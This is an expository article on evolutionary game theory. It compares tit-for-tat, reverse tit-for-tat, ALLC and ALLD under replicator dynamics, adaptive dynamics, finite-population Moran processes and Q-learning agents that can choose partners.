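| 20% | 20% | 40% | 76% tit-for-tat, 24% ALLC |

In the second row, ALLD reaches 93% of the population but then dies out. It grows at first by exploiting ALLC players, but once they are nearly gone, ALLD players mostly meet each other and earn nothing. Tit-for-tat players also earn almost nothing from ALLD, but they earn b − c from each other.

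Without ALLD, tit-for-tat and ALLC both earn b − c, so their shares stay constant under the equation. Every mixture of the two is therefore an equilibrium, but some mixtures resist ALLD better than others. If a few ALLD players arrive when tit-for-tat makes up more than c/(δb), or 37%, of the population, they start to die out at once. If tit-for-tat makes up less than 5.6%, they take over. In between, they spread for a while and then collapse, leaving tit-for-tat more common than before. For example, an invasion that begins with tit-for-tat at 20% leaves it at 69%.

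Brandt and Sigmund draw an odd conclusion from this, which is that cooperation is safer when defectors try to invade often. Each failed invasion clears out ALLC players. If invasions are rare, random drift has time to carry tit-for-tat's share below 5.6%, and the next one succeeds. (The replicator equation contains no drift, so they have to bring it in from outside as occasional random shocks.)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the picture is similar, and tit-for-tat needs 5.9% of the population to grow against ALLD alone.

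### Errors turn the resting places into a cycle

Errors break the tie between tit-for-tat and ALLC. When most players use tit-for-tat, ALLC does better because it avoids cycles of retaliation. When nearly everyone uses ALLC, tit-for-tat does slightly better because it avoids the cost of cooperating after an opponent defects by mistake. With b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and an error in 1% of moves, the two strategies do equally well when tit-for-tat makes up 6.7% of the population.

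When ALLD is also present, 6.7% is again the threshold. ALLD takes over below it, while above it the three strategies cycle indefinitely, with tit-for-tat displacing ALLD, ALLC displacing tit-for-tat, and ALLD displacing ALLC. The size of the cycle depends on the starting shares and stays constant over time, but the averages over a full cycle are always 57% ALLC, 38% tit-for-tat and 5% ALLD.

ALLD's average share depends on how long games last compared with the gap between errors. If games last ten rounds on average and errors become rarer and rarer, its share falls towards zero. If games never end, all three strategies' shares approach one third with these payoffs, however rare the errors are. Brandt and Sigmund point out that the result depends on the order in which the two limits are taken. Assuming endless games with "vanishing" errors therefore favours defection.

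The kind of error also matters. If players sometimes defect by mistake but never cooperate by mistake, two tit-for-tat players in an endless game eventually defect forever, because no error can restore cooperation. They then earn no more than two ALLD players.

The cycle is also sensitive to small changes in the model. Brandt and Sigmund discuss a model by Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak with no errors, in which tit-for-tat players instead incur a small fixed cost for watching their opponents. The swings then widen, and ALLD eventually takes over for almost every starting point. Xu and Wang let players switch strategy at random, and for some switching rates the population settles into a steady cycle. Because these changes lead to different long-run outcomes, it is hard to put much faith in any one of them as a forecast.

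### Adding reverse tit-for-tat

None of these three-strategy models includes reverse tit-for-tat, so they can't show whether it would spread. The payoffs in the example with errors are enough to find out. These are the averages per round against each strategy in the cycle, with reverse tit-for-tat opening with defection. The last column is the average over the cycle's mix of 57% ALLC, 38% tit-for-tat and 5% ALLD:

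| Player | Against ALLC | Against tit-for-tat | Against ALLD | Over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 1.98 | 1.95 | −0.96 | 1.83 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1.99 | 1.83 | −0.09 | 1.83 |
| **ALLD** | 2.96 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 1.83 |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | 2.95 | 1.06 | −0.85 | 2.06 |

The three residents must earn the same over a cycle, or one would grow at the others' expense. A few reverse tit-for-tat players would multiply because they earn more than the residents. Reverse tit-for-tat exploits ALLC almost as well as ALLD does, and it earns three times as much as ALLD against tit-for-tat. If it opens with cooperation, its average falls only to 2.03.

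It does well here only because ALLD is rare. In a population of mostly ALLD players, it earns less than ALLD or tit-for-tat. ALLD also earns 2.64 a round against it, so its spread improves ALLD's prospects. Its ability to enter a population therefore doesn't show that it can last there.

LaPorte and Nowak say that reverse tit-for-tat performs poorly in evolutionary simulations, and cite a 1992 article by the economist John Nachbar on games with a fixed number of rounds. Such games put all cooperative strategies at a disadvantage. If both players know which round is the last, they can safely defect in it. Both will therefore do so, so cooperating in the round before can't earn anything either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

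Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulation of evolution because only certain strategies could take part. This restriction removed the equilibrium in which everyone defects and created many in which everyone cooperates. In Nachbar's new simulations, which kept the equilibria of the full game, cooperation always died out eventually, though a population could stay partly cooperative for so long that it seemed to have settled. A poor result for reverse tit-for-tat in finitely repeated games may therefore not carry over to games in which another round is always possible, since its opponents there are different.

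### A hundred strategies at once

In 1989, Nowak and Sigmund began studying strategies defined by p, q and the probability of cooperating on the first move. These strategies include the eight fixed rules. In long games with errors, only p and q matter.

Their best-known simulation appeared in *Nature* in 1992. As Szabó and Fáth describe it, the simulation started with 100 reactive strategies with randomly chosen p and q, all equally common, and used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each generation, a strategy's new share was its old share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff, which is the replicator equation in discrete steps.

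Szabó and Fáth reran the simulation with 225 strategies spaced evenly over the square, with p and q each ranging from 0.01 to 0.99. Against this starting mix, the strategies nearest the four corners earn roughly 3.0 (ALLD), 2.3 (reverse tit-for-tat), 2.2 (tit-for-tat) and 1.5 (ALLC). These payoffs are close to those against an even mix of the four rules alone.

The strategies near ALLD grew rapidly at the expense of those near ALLC, and as the latter disappeared, the average payoff fell towards 1. A small group of strategies near tit-for-tat remained, still cooperating with each other. Even a small group could spread, because at this level of noise tit-for-tat at (0.99, 0.01) earns 2.25 against itself and outgrows ALLD once it makes up about 0.8% of a population containing only those two strategies. This group took over, and the average payoff rose steeply.

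Once tit-for-tat had become common, a more forgiving strategy could spread. A player at (0.99, 0.08), who forgives 8% of defections, earns 2.77 against tit-for-tat players, who earn 2.25 against each other. Against this more forgiving player, another of its kind earns 2.88 and a tit-for-tat player earns 2.80. The more forgiving strategy therefore does better at every stage of the takeover, which was well under way by about generation 750. Still more forgiving strategies followed, with q at 0.15, 0.22, 0.29 and finally 0.36. The last two values lie on either side of 1/3, the value for generous tit-for-tat with these payoffs.

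Seven strategies led at some point, and the strategy nearest reverse tit-for-tat never did. It started slightly ahead of tit-for-tat, but it depended on exploiting unconditional cooperators, which disappeared first.

The simulation is good evidence that tit-for-tat can help generous tit-for-tat take over, even though tit-for-tat itself doesn't last. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because no new strategies can appear after the start. If every value of p and q is equally likely, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 random strategies has both p above 0.9 and q below 0.1. Without a strategy close to tit-for-tat, there may be nothing to displace the defectors.

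The result also depends on what players can remember. In a second *Nature* paper, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) described later simulations with mutation, in which win-stay-lose-shift did unexpectedly well. Reactive players cannot use that rule, so the earlier simulation could not have produced it.

### Evolution by small steps

The replicator equation describes how the shares of many strategies in a population change. Adaptive dynamics starts with a population in which everyone uses the same strategy. That shared strategy moves a small step in the direction that would raise a slightly different mutant's payoff fastest, and the process repeats from the new strategy.

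In the donation game, the direction of evolution depends on the residents' degree of reciprocity, r. Cooperating more increases a player's payoff only when r is above c/b. Raising either p or q makes a player cooperate more, so both probabilities rise in the triangle near tit-for-tat where r is above c/b, and both fall everywhere else. LaPorte and Nowak note that a population never crosses the boundary between these two regions.

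The two probabilities don't change equally fast. A change in p matters only after the opponent has cooperated, and a change in q only after it has defected, so in a population that cooperates in a share x of its moves, they change in the ratio x to 1 − x. For reactive strategies this equals q to 1 − p, which means that the population travels along part of a circle centred on the tit-for-tat corner. The four rules fare as follows:

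| Starting point | Direction of change | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat**, with a few errors | q rises | Generous tit-for-tat |
| **ALLC** | p falls, then q as well | ALLD, along a quarter of a circle |
| **ALLD** | None | ALLD |
| **Reverse tit-for-tat** | q falls, while p is already 0 | ALLD, along the edge of the square |

With b = 3, c = 1 and one error in a hundred moves, a population that starts at tit-for-tat becomes more forgiving until q reaches about 0.66. Without errors, q has no effect on payoffs, and the population can stay at any value of q up to 1 − c/b.

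For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the boundary is curved. The degree of reciprocity needed to make cooperation worthwhile rises from 1/4 in a population that hardly ever cooperates to 2/3 in one that nearly always does. When errors are very rare, tit-for-tat then evolves towards q = 1/3, close to where the simulation with 225 strategies settled.

The two methods give different results for defectors, though. When c is a third of b, the triangle covers only 22% of the square, and a population that starts outside it becomes less cooperative. A population that reaches ALLD stays there, because a mutant that is only slightly more reciprocal has nobody to reciprocate with. In the simulation, ALLD-like strategies dominated the population but then lost that dominance, because tit-for-tat, which is far from ALLD on the square, was already present and common enough for its users to meet each other. García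 and van Veelen likewise point out, in discussing Nowak and Sigmund's work, that tit-for-tat has difficulty establishing cooperation when everyone else is alike but can start the move to cooperation in a mixed population.

Tit-for-tat seems to play the same part when the number of rounds is limited. In *Invasion dynamics of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Sigmund and Nowak (1995) extended adaptive dynamics to games with finitely many rounds and again found tit-for-tat's role to be "essential, but transient".

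Both methods reliably show which strategies do better than others in a given population, but they are much less reliable about what happens to rare strategies. In the replicator equation, ALLC can fall to one player in a billion and later recover if errors give it an advantage. In a population of a million, it would be extinct and could return only if someone tried it again. Adaptive dynamics introduces new strategies, but only ones that closely resemble the old. LaPorte and Nowak contrast it with simulations of finite populations in which mutants can come from anywhere on the square and a population can leave ALLD.

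## Models of evolution in small populations with chance and mutation

In a finite population, strategies can die out by chance, and mutation can bring them back. Such a population never settles, so modellers measure a strategy's success by the share of time the population spends at it.

### Takeovers, one mutant at a time

The usual model is the Moran process, which keeps the population at a fixed size N. At each step one player reproduces or, in cultural evolution, is imitated, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. A common version makes the chance of being copied proportional to exp(βπ), where π is the player's payoff and β is the strength of selection. Payoffs have no effect when β = 0, while at high β even a small payoff advantage nearly decides who is copied. With a small probability μ, the copy mutates and takes a randomly chosen strategy instead.

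If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's descendants either take over or die out before the next mutant appears. Fudenberg and Imhof (2004), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, show that the population then spends almost all of its time with everyone using the same strategy. This simplifies the problem a great deal, because all that matters is how likely a single mutant of each kind is to take over from each kind of resident. If i mutants earn dᵢ more per round than the residents do, that chance is

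ρ = 1 / [1 + Σₖ exp(−β(d₁ + … + dₖ))], with k running from 1 to N − 1.

A mutant that always earns the same as the residents takes over with probability 1/N.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, by García and Traulsen, uses N = 20, β = 1, δ = 0.9 and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With these settings, when i tit-for-tat players are in a population of ALLD players, their payoff advantage over the defectors is dᵢ = (1.8i − 4)/19. A lone tit-for-tat player therefore earns 0.12 less than the defectors, two still earn slightly less, and three or more earn more. In an infinite population, a lone mutant could never spread. In a population of twenty, tit-for-tat sometimes increases by chance from one player to three, and a lone mutant's probability of taking over is 14%, nearly three times the 5% for a neutral mutant. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*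 showed more generally that a single reciprocator can have a net advantage when it invades defectors.

### The cycle among three strategies

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied ALLC, ALLD and tit-for-tat in small populations with chance and mutation, and found that populations cycle from ALLD to tit-for-tat, then to ALLC and back to ALLD. The population can spend practically all of its time at tit-for-tat, even though ALLD is the only strict equilibrium of the three, meaning that when everyone plays ALLD, any player who switches does worse.

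This happens because some steps of the cycle take much longer than others. With the settings above, an ALLD mutant takes over an ALLC population 69% of the time, and a tit-for-tat mutant takes over an ALLD population 14% of the time. An ALLC mutant can take over a tit-for-tat population only by drift, and does so 5% of the time. The population stays longest with the strategy that mutants are least likely to replace, so it spends 72% of its time at tit-for-tat, 24% at ALLD and 5% at ALLC.

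Imhof and colleagues also subtract a small complexity cost from tit-for-tat's payoff for keeping track of opponents. With this cost, ALLD takes over nearly every population in the replicator equation. The cost also gives ALLC an advantage over tit-for-tat, and selection then drives the population round the whole cycle. In a population of 20, though, a cost of 0.01 points per round only lowers tit-for-tat's share from 72% to 69%. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) analyses the cycles mathematically and attributes them to chance fluctuations that the dynamics amplify.

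Implementation errors hurt tit-for-tat far more. In infinitely repeated games with very rare errors, two tit-for-tat players average only 2 points with these payoffs, while an ALLC player among them gets 3. An ALLC mutant takes over a tit-for-tat population 60% of the time instead of 5%. The population soon leaves tit-for-tat and spends 67% of its time at ALLD.

Baek and colleagues get much the same result for all four last-move rules in a population of 100, with one error in a hundred moves and fairly weak selection. ALLD holds the population 61.9% of the time. A lone tit-for-tat mutant still has a 1.3% chance of taking over an ALLD population, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant, although tit-for-tat needs two players to have an advantage over ALLD. A single ALLC player has an advantage among tit-for-tat players, as does a single ALLD player among ALLC players.

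### Is the three-strategy set biased?

García and Traulsen object to including only ALLC, ALLD and tit-for-tat. A player who sees the opponent's last move could also use other strategies, and this selection favours cooperation. Without errors, two of the three cooperate fully with their own kind, so the population would cooperate two thirds of the time even if payoffs had no effect. With all eight combinations of rule and opening move, it would cooperate exactly half the time. García and Traulsen consider the model of Imhof and colleagues a nice illustration of the cycles, but they therefore think it would be problematic to use it to explain why cooperation evolves.

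They compare strategy sets by simulation and conclude that the small one overestimates cooperation, an effect they call "modest but noticeable". We can calculate its size from the takeover probabilities. The table below gives the shares of time, in per cent, for N = 20, β = 1 and very rare mutations. The rows without errors use δ = 0.9, and the rows with errors use endless games. In rows without errors that include only one version of reverse tit-for-tat, that version opens with defection.

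| Strategies allowed | ALLD | Tit-for-tat | ALLC | Reverse tit-for-tat | Others | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC, ALLD, tit-for-tat** | 24 | 72 | 5 | – | – | 76 |
| **The same, plus reverse tit-for-tat** | 23 | 72 | 3 | 2 | – | 76 |
| **All eight except the two reverse ones** | 19 | 67 | 3 | – | 12 | 72 |
| **All eight** | 19 | 67 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 71 |
| **Three rules, very rare errors** | 67 | 17 | 15 | – | – | 24 |
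| **Four rules, very rare errors** | 69 | 17 | 7 | 6 | – | 19 |

The three-strategy set overestimates cooperation by five to six percentage points, and only about one of those points is due to reverse tit-for-tat. Most of the difference comes from a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects, which makes up the whole population 10% of the time. García and Traulsen give this strategy as an example of one that modellers would normally discard, although it can be about as common as ALLD.

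Reverse tit-for-tat has a larger effect when players make errors, lowering cooperation from 24% to 19%, mainly by adding a second route from ALLC to ALLD. A reverse tit-for-tat mutant easily takes over an ALLC population, and ALLD then replaces it. Baek and colleagues describe the same route and say that removing it would change the general dynamics only slightly. The ranking in the table supports this. Whether or not reverse tit-for-tat is allowed, ALLD leads by a wide margin with errors, and tit-for-tat does without them.

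A biased set of strategies can distort results more in other models. García and Traulsen describe a game in which players may contribute to a common pool, keep their money or stay out, and may pay to punish others. Cooperation flourished in the original model, which had four strategies and in which the only punishers were contributors who punished those who did not contribute. It collapsed when the model included all 24 combinations, among them defectors who punish contributors. But it survived in a version with nine strategies, in which players who stay out can neither punish nor be punished. Modellers therefore have to decide what players can plausibly see and do, rather than simply include every strategy.

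### Which mutants can arise

Admitting a strategy to a model also means deciding how often mutation produces it. Most models make all mutants equally likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, question this, and point out that it matters even if mutations are extremely rare. With two strategies A and B, the population spends more time at A if

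(rate of mutation from B to A) × (chance that A takes over from B)

is larger than the same product with A and B exchanged. At any finite strength of selection, a lopsided enough mutation rate can therefore reverse the outcome.

The main example uses the eight last-move strategies. Each specifies an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. In one version of the model, a mutant can have any of the other seven strategies. In the second, a mutation can change only one of the three moves. The second version seems at least as natural, since people may adjust a habit more readily than replace it. In that version, tit-for-tat is the most common strategy over a much narrower range of selection strengths.

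When mutations change only one answer at a time, a tit-for-tat mutant can no longer appear in an ALLD population, because the two strategies differ in both the opening and the reply to cooperation. The population must first go through another strategy, such as suspicious tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat differs from ALLC in only one answer, so it is still as vulnerable to ALLC mutants as before. For the population of 20 in the table, changing one answer at a time cuts tit-for-tat's share from 67% to 37%, raises ALLD's from 19% to 48%, and lowers cooperation from 71% to 43%. All eight strategies are present in both cases. How mutants arise makes a much bigger difference here than whether the model includes reverse tit-for-tat.

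### The whole square of reactive strategies

Players who can cooperate with any probability have infinitely many strategies, so a modeller can't list every pairing. Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of direct reciprocity*, used simulation instead. They started with a population in which everyone used the same strategy, drew a mutant at random from the square, and let it take over with the probability given by the Moran process. They then repeated this with new mutants. The simulated populations spent most of their time near ALLD and near generous tit-for-tat.

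LaPorte and Nowak simplified this process to solve it exactly. Their version has no population size. A mutant always takes over if it earns more against the residents than they earn against each other. Otherwise it fails, except with a small probability μ that it takes over anyway.

Their invasion rule for the donation game is short. Let r be the residents' degree of reciprocity, x the rate at which they cooperate with each other, and x′ the rate at which the mutant would cooperate with a copy of itself. The mutant takes over if

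(r − c/b)(x′ − x) > 0.

This follows from the earlier result that cooperating more gives a higher payoff against an opponent whose r is above c/b. The mutant's rate of cooperation with residents exceeds the residents' rate with each other by (x′ − x)(1 − r′)/(1 − rr′), where r′ is the mutant's degree of reciprocity. The factor multiplying (x′ − x) is positive, so if mutants cooperate with each other more than residents do, they also cooperate more with residents.

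On the square, strategies with the same x lie on a straight line through the tit-for-tat corner. Every mutant above the residents' line can invade if the residents are in the cooperative triangle, and every mutant below it can invade if they are outside. With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, residents at (0.5, 0.1) have r = 0.4 and x = 0.17. They reciprocate enough for mutants to benefit from cooperating more than they do, so reverse tit-for-tat, with x = 0.5, can invade. Once it takes over, the population is outside the triangle, where less cooperative mutants succeed.

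LaPorte and Nowak ran the process with and without the strategies that have negative r, which make up half of the square. Without these strategies, cooperation averages more than one half whenever c/b is below 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, at any level of noise. With them, c/b has to be below about 0.225 when μ is one in 10,000, so the benefit to the other player must be at least 4.4 times the cooperator's cost instead of 3.4 times.

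Between those two thresholds, the modeller's choice of strategy set determines whether cooperation is above or below 50%. At c/b = 1/4 with this amount of noise, their equations give about 76% cooperation without the negative strategies and about 36% with them. When c/b is well below 0.225 or well above 0.293, cooperation is on the same side of 50% with either set.

The gap also shrinks as the noise μ falls, but very slowly. At one forced takeover in 100 million, the lower threshold is still only about 0.26. The half of the square with negative r makes no more difference than this because its strategies tend to be middling cooperators, and a mutant has to cooperate even more than highly cooperative residents in the triangle to displace them. Of all strategies that cooperate with themselves more than 95% of the time, only one in twenty has a negative r.

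A negative strategy is the most common in one setting, where selection is so weak that payoffs have only a slight effect. Baek and colleagues find that in this setting a generous strategy is the most common when c/b is below 1/4, and ALLD is when c/b exceeds 2/5. Between these values, the most common strategy never cooperates after cooperation and occasionally cooperates after defection. It lies on the edge between ALLD and reverse tit-for-tat, much nearer to ALLD, so a model restricted to positive r would exclude it.

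### Stag hunts and snowdrift games

In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy with negative r can't be stable, whatever the payoffs. Cooperating with a player who uses it lowers the cooperator's payoff in the current round and makes that player less likely to cooperate in the next. ALLD therefore does better against these residents than they do against each other.

Other games leave more room. LaPorte and Nowak call a strategy "stable with probability 1" if a mutant drawn at random from the square is certain to earn less against the residents than they earn themselves. They find that negative strategies can pass this test only if

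K = R + P − S − T

is positive. K compares the payoffs for making the same move with the payoffs for making different moves. It is positive in every stag hunt and negative in every snowdrift game.

This is the opposite of what one might expect, since reverse tit-for-tat looks more at home in a snowdrift game.

Suppose that a mutant cooperates at a constant rate y. The residents then cooperate with it at the rate q + ry, and the mutant's payoff contains the term K × y × (q + ry), so its y² term is Kry². A population that cooperates only some of the time can be stable only if the best y lies between 0 and 1, which requires Kr to be negative. In a stag hunt, where matching pays, K is positive, so the residents must cooperate less when the mutant cooperates more, while in a snowdrift game K is negative, so they must cooperate more.

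For example, take a stag hunt with R = 3, T = P = 1 and S = 0, and residents at (0.3, 0.5), who are slightly more cooperative after a defection. A mutant that cooperates at rate y earns 1 + 0.5y − 0.6y². This is highest at y = 0.42, which is also the rate at which residents cooperate with each other. The population is stable, even though its members earn 1.10 each and would each earn 3 if they all cooperated. Full cooperation and full defection are also stable in this game.

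In a snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, a corresponding stable strategy is about (0.64, 0.44), which is mildly reciprocal. Reverse tit-for-tat itself, with r = −1, is not stable in either kind of game.

### Players who also remember their own move

Baek and colleagues compared fixed rules with probabilistic strategies in the donation game, giving each type memory of either the opponent's last move or both players' last moves. If players remember nothing, defection wins. If they remember the opponent's move and cooperating lowers the donor's payoff only a little, probabilistic strategies bring more cooperation than fixed rules, since they include generous tit-for-tat. If cooperating lowers the payoff a lot, fixed rules do slightly better, because a third of all mutants in an ALLD population are then tit-for-tat players, while a randomly drawn probabilistic strategy is rarely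 close enough to tit-for-tat to invade.

Cooperation generally does better when players remember their own last move as well as their opponent's. Among the sixteen fixed memory-one rules, win-stay-lose-shift is the most common when c/b is low, accounting for 26.0% of the time against 10.9% for ALLD. With strong selection, its share can approach 100%. An ALLD player can exploit it only every other round, so its payoff alternates between T and P, which averages more than R only if c/b is above 1/2. In one example with c/b above 1/2, ALLD is more common than win-stay-lose-shift, at 26.6% against 7.8%.

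No set of last-move rules includes win-stay-lose-shift, so here the limit on memory has a larger effect than the choice of strategies within it.

In the sets with more memory, the most favoured strategy at intermediate costs and under weak selection cooperates only after the player has cooperated and the opponent has defected. An ALLD mutant would easily invade it, but mutants drawn from a continuous range of probabilities are almost never exactly ALLD. Against nearly all other mutants, the strategy behaves like ALLD, while occasionally cooperating with copies of itself. When Baek and colleagues made mutants with probabilities near 0 and 1 more likely, cooperation at intermediate costs rose, and the rise was dramatic when errors were also very rare.

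### Population size, selection and the mutation rate

The population size of 20 is arbitrary, though convenient for calculation. For the three strategies without errors, average cooperation is 76% with 20 players, 83% with 100, 50% with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

Population size has two opposing effects on cooperation. In a larger population, drift takes longer to replace tit-for-tat with ALLC, which favours cooperation. But tit-for-tat also needs more players before it earns more than ALLD: 3 out of 20, 7 out of 100, or 57 out of 1,000. Drift can increase a lone mutant's descendants to three, and occasionally to 57, but not past 550 in a population of 10,000. Very strong selection also makes it hard for tit-for-tat to spread, even in a small population, because the first tit-for-tat mutant earns slightly less than the defectors. With 20 players and β = 50, the population spends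 98% of its time at ALLD.

These figures depend on mutations being so rare that mutants always arrive one at a time. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) investigates when that approximation is accurate. It singles out games in which the best reply to each of two strategies is the other one. Neither strategy easily eliminates the other in these games, so the two can share a population for a very long time, and another mutant may well appear during that time.

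More frequent mutation can also increase cooperation. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) report that with one round of memory, high levels of cooperation normally require b to be at least twice c. They find that an intermediate mutation rate allows high levels even when b is only just above c and players use very little information. One reason is that mutation keeps the population diverse, which makes ALLD less stable. In a large population of defectors, a tit-for-tat player then no longer depends on luck for others like it to appear.

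### Checking a small set against a full one

García and Traulsen accept that a simple three-strategy model may be appropriate, but ask modellers to repeat the analysis with a set of strategies that isn't biased. They suggest running the large set on a computer first to see which strategies matter, and then doing the mathematics on those. They answer the objection that nobody behaves like some of the added strategies by arguing that a rare strategy can still provide a path into or out of cooperation. A model that includes such a strategy can also explain why it is rare, instead of assuming that it is.

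The set of ALLC, ALLD and tit-for-tat passes this test fairly well in a population of 20 when all mutations are equally likely, since the full set gives the same winner and a similar amount of cooperation. The positive half of the reactive square fails the test at c/b = 1/4. Either result would be hard to guess without running both models, and a check at one cost or mutation rate doesn't establish what happens at others.

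A set of strategies is also complete only for a given amount of memory, and most models assume that all players have the same amount. Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*. They let players learn against each other when some can use only unconditional strategies, some only reactive strategies, and some any memory-one strategy. They find that players with a smaller set of strategies can sometimes do better than those with a larger one.

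## Q-learning agents that see one past move

In evolutionary models, strategies spread because players copy each other or leave offspring. A Q-learning agent instead learns only from its own rewards and doesn't know what others have earned. With a memory of one move, it chooses from the same four rules, but it may not settle on the one that imitation favours.

### Learning with a two-row table

The agent's four estimates of future reward fit in a table with one row for each move the opponent may have made last. For a tit-for-tat agent, again with invented numbers, it might look like this:

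| Opponent's last move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| **Defected** | 2.0 | 2.9 |

After each round, the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next row − old value).

The learning rate α sets how much a single round counts, and γ is the discount factor. The next row is the one for the move the opponent has just made.

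Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The opponent cooperated last time, and now both players cooperate. The agent gets 3 and stays in the top row, where the best value is 7.1. The sum in the brackets is 3 + 6.39 − 7.1 = 2.29, so the value of cooperating rises from 7.1 to 7.33. If the opponent defects instead, the agent gets 0 and moves to the bottom row, and the value falls from 7.1 to 6.65. If this happens again with the other entries unchanged, the value falls to 6.25. This is below the 6.4 for defecting, so the agent has switched from tit-for-tat to ALLD.

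To label an agent, researchers check which value is higher in each row. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, give the four types plain names:

| Better move after cooperation | Better move after defection | Strategy | Plain name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | ALLC | Cooperator |
| Cooperate | Defect | Tit-for-tat | Retaliator |
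| Defect | Cooperate | Reverse tit-for-tat | Reverser |
| Defect | Defect | ALLD | Defector |

The label ignores the size of the gap between the two values. This doesn't matter much for an agent that explores by moving at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the move with the higher value. It matters more under Boltzmann exploration, where the agent chooses the better move with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) at the usual setting, with d being the gap. The agent in the example would then cooperate 67% of the time after cooperation and 29% of the time after defection, far from the tit-for-tat corner. With a gap of 5, it would try the worse move only about once in 150 choices.

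### Two agents with no choice of partner

Anastassacos and colleagues found that when two Q-learning agents that see one past move play only each other, both learn to defect every time. This looks like a missed opportunity, because an agent facing tit-for-tat does best by cooperating. For payoffs of 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, Son and colleagues calculate that always cooperating against tit-for-tat earns a discounted total of 20, while always defecting earns −19.5.

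The trouble is that a two-row table gives cooperation no credit for this. Both players move at the same time, so the agent's move can't influence the opponent's move in that round, and the opponent's move is what determines the agent's next row. Cooperating and defecting therefore lead to the same next row on average, and they differ only in the immediate reward, which is always higher for defecting. A tit-for-tat opponent does reward cooperation one round later, but the agent adds that reward to the entry for whatever it does in the later round. Against any opponent with a fixed rule, then, an agent that updates in this way and keeps trying both moves ends up at ALLD. (Two agents that are both still learning can depart from this for a while, because neither is a fixed opponent.)

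A simulation in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) fits this argument. The researchers placed agents on a grid and varied how many neighbours each agent played and watched. With one neighbour, which gives a two-row table, agents defected persistently and cooperated only when exploring, even though the payoffs (1.1, 1, 0 and −0.1) meant that defecting gained only 0.1 per round. Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours.

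Two agents can do better if they also see their own last move. Their tables then have four rows, and cooperating leads to a different row from defecting, so the values in the table can reflect the consequences of each move. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, find that if agents forget slowly and value the future highly, both come to act like win-stay-lose-shift and mostly cooperate. Otherwise they first become tolerant of each other's defections and then settle on ALLD.

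Theoretical results are similar. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) shows that win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium between two such learners if the discount factor is large enough. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once against it gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so a discount factor of 1/2 is enough. If the temptation payoff is 5, the player gains 2 and loses 2, so no discount factor below 1 is enough. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a table favouring defection in all four rows is consistent with the update rule, so ALLD is always possible too.

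Larger groups of two-row learners usually defect too when paired at random. Son and colleagues put 32 agents on networks, where each agent played randomly chosen neighbours. On random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. This outcome was less common on sparser networks and on networks with longer paths between agents. Son and colleagues suggest that agents with many neighbours rarely meet the same behaviour twice in a row, which makes the future matter less, and that defection spreads faster when paths are short.

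### Letting agents choose whom to play

Anastassacos and colleagues changed only how agents were paired. In every round, each agent saw every other agent's last move and chose one agent to play, which couldn't refuse. An agent whose last move appealed to others might therefore play many games in a round, while one that nobody chose played only the game it started itself. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the agents received no other reward for cooperating or choosing well.

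With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. With partner selection, the population went through four phases. Until about episode 2,500, agents chose partners more or less at random, and almost all of them learned to defect. They then learned to choose partners who had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. But this gave cooperators more games, and exploration let some of them discover that cooperating could benefit them.

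From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell steeply because agents were learning to defect against partners that had just defected. Mutual cooperation began rising around episode 7,500 and was the most common outcome by episode 10,000, when 90% of the partners agents chose had cooperated on their last move. By about episode 15,000, most agents used tit-for-tat and the population had largely settled.

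Reverse tit-for-tat disappeared early, while most agents were turning to ALLD. This is probably because it differs from ALLD only in the bottom row, where it cooperates with agents that have just defected. At this stage most of those agents will defect again, so it gets 0 instead of 1. Once it learns to defect in that row, it has become ALLD. An ALLD agent can become tit-for-tat by changing only the top row, whereas a reverse tit-for-tat agent needs to change both.

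Agents with a two-row table can always learn reverse tit-for-tat, whereas a modeller can leave it out of a list of strategies. In this experiment, the agents gave it up before cooperation began to spread.

### Why ALLC can earn more than tit-for-tat

While tit-for-tat, the most common strategy, was spreading, ALLC agents earned the most, and the gap between the highest and lowest earners was at its widest. When a tit-for-tat agent punishes a defector, its last move is a defection, so others are less likely to choose it in the next round, even though the defection was deserved. An ALLC agent has this problem only when it explores.

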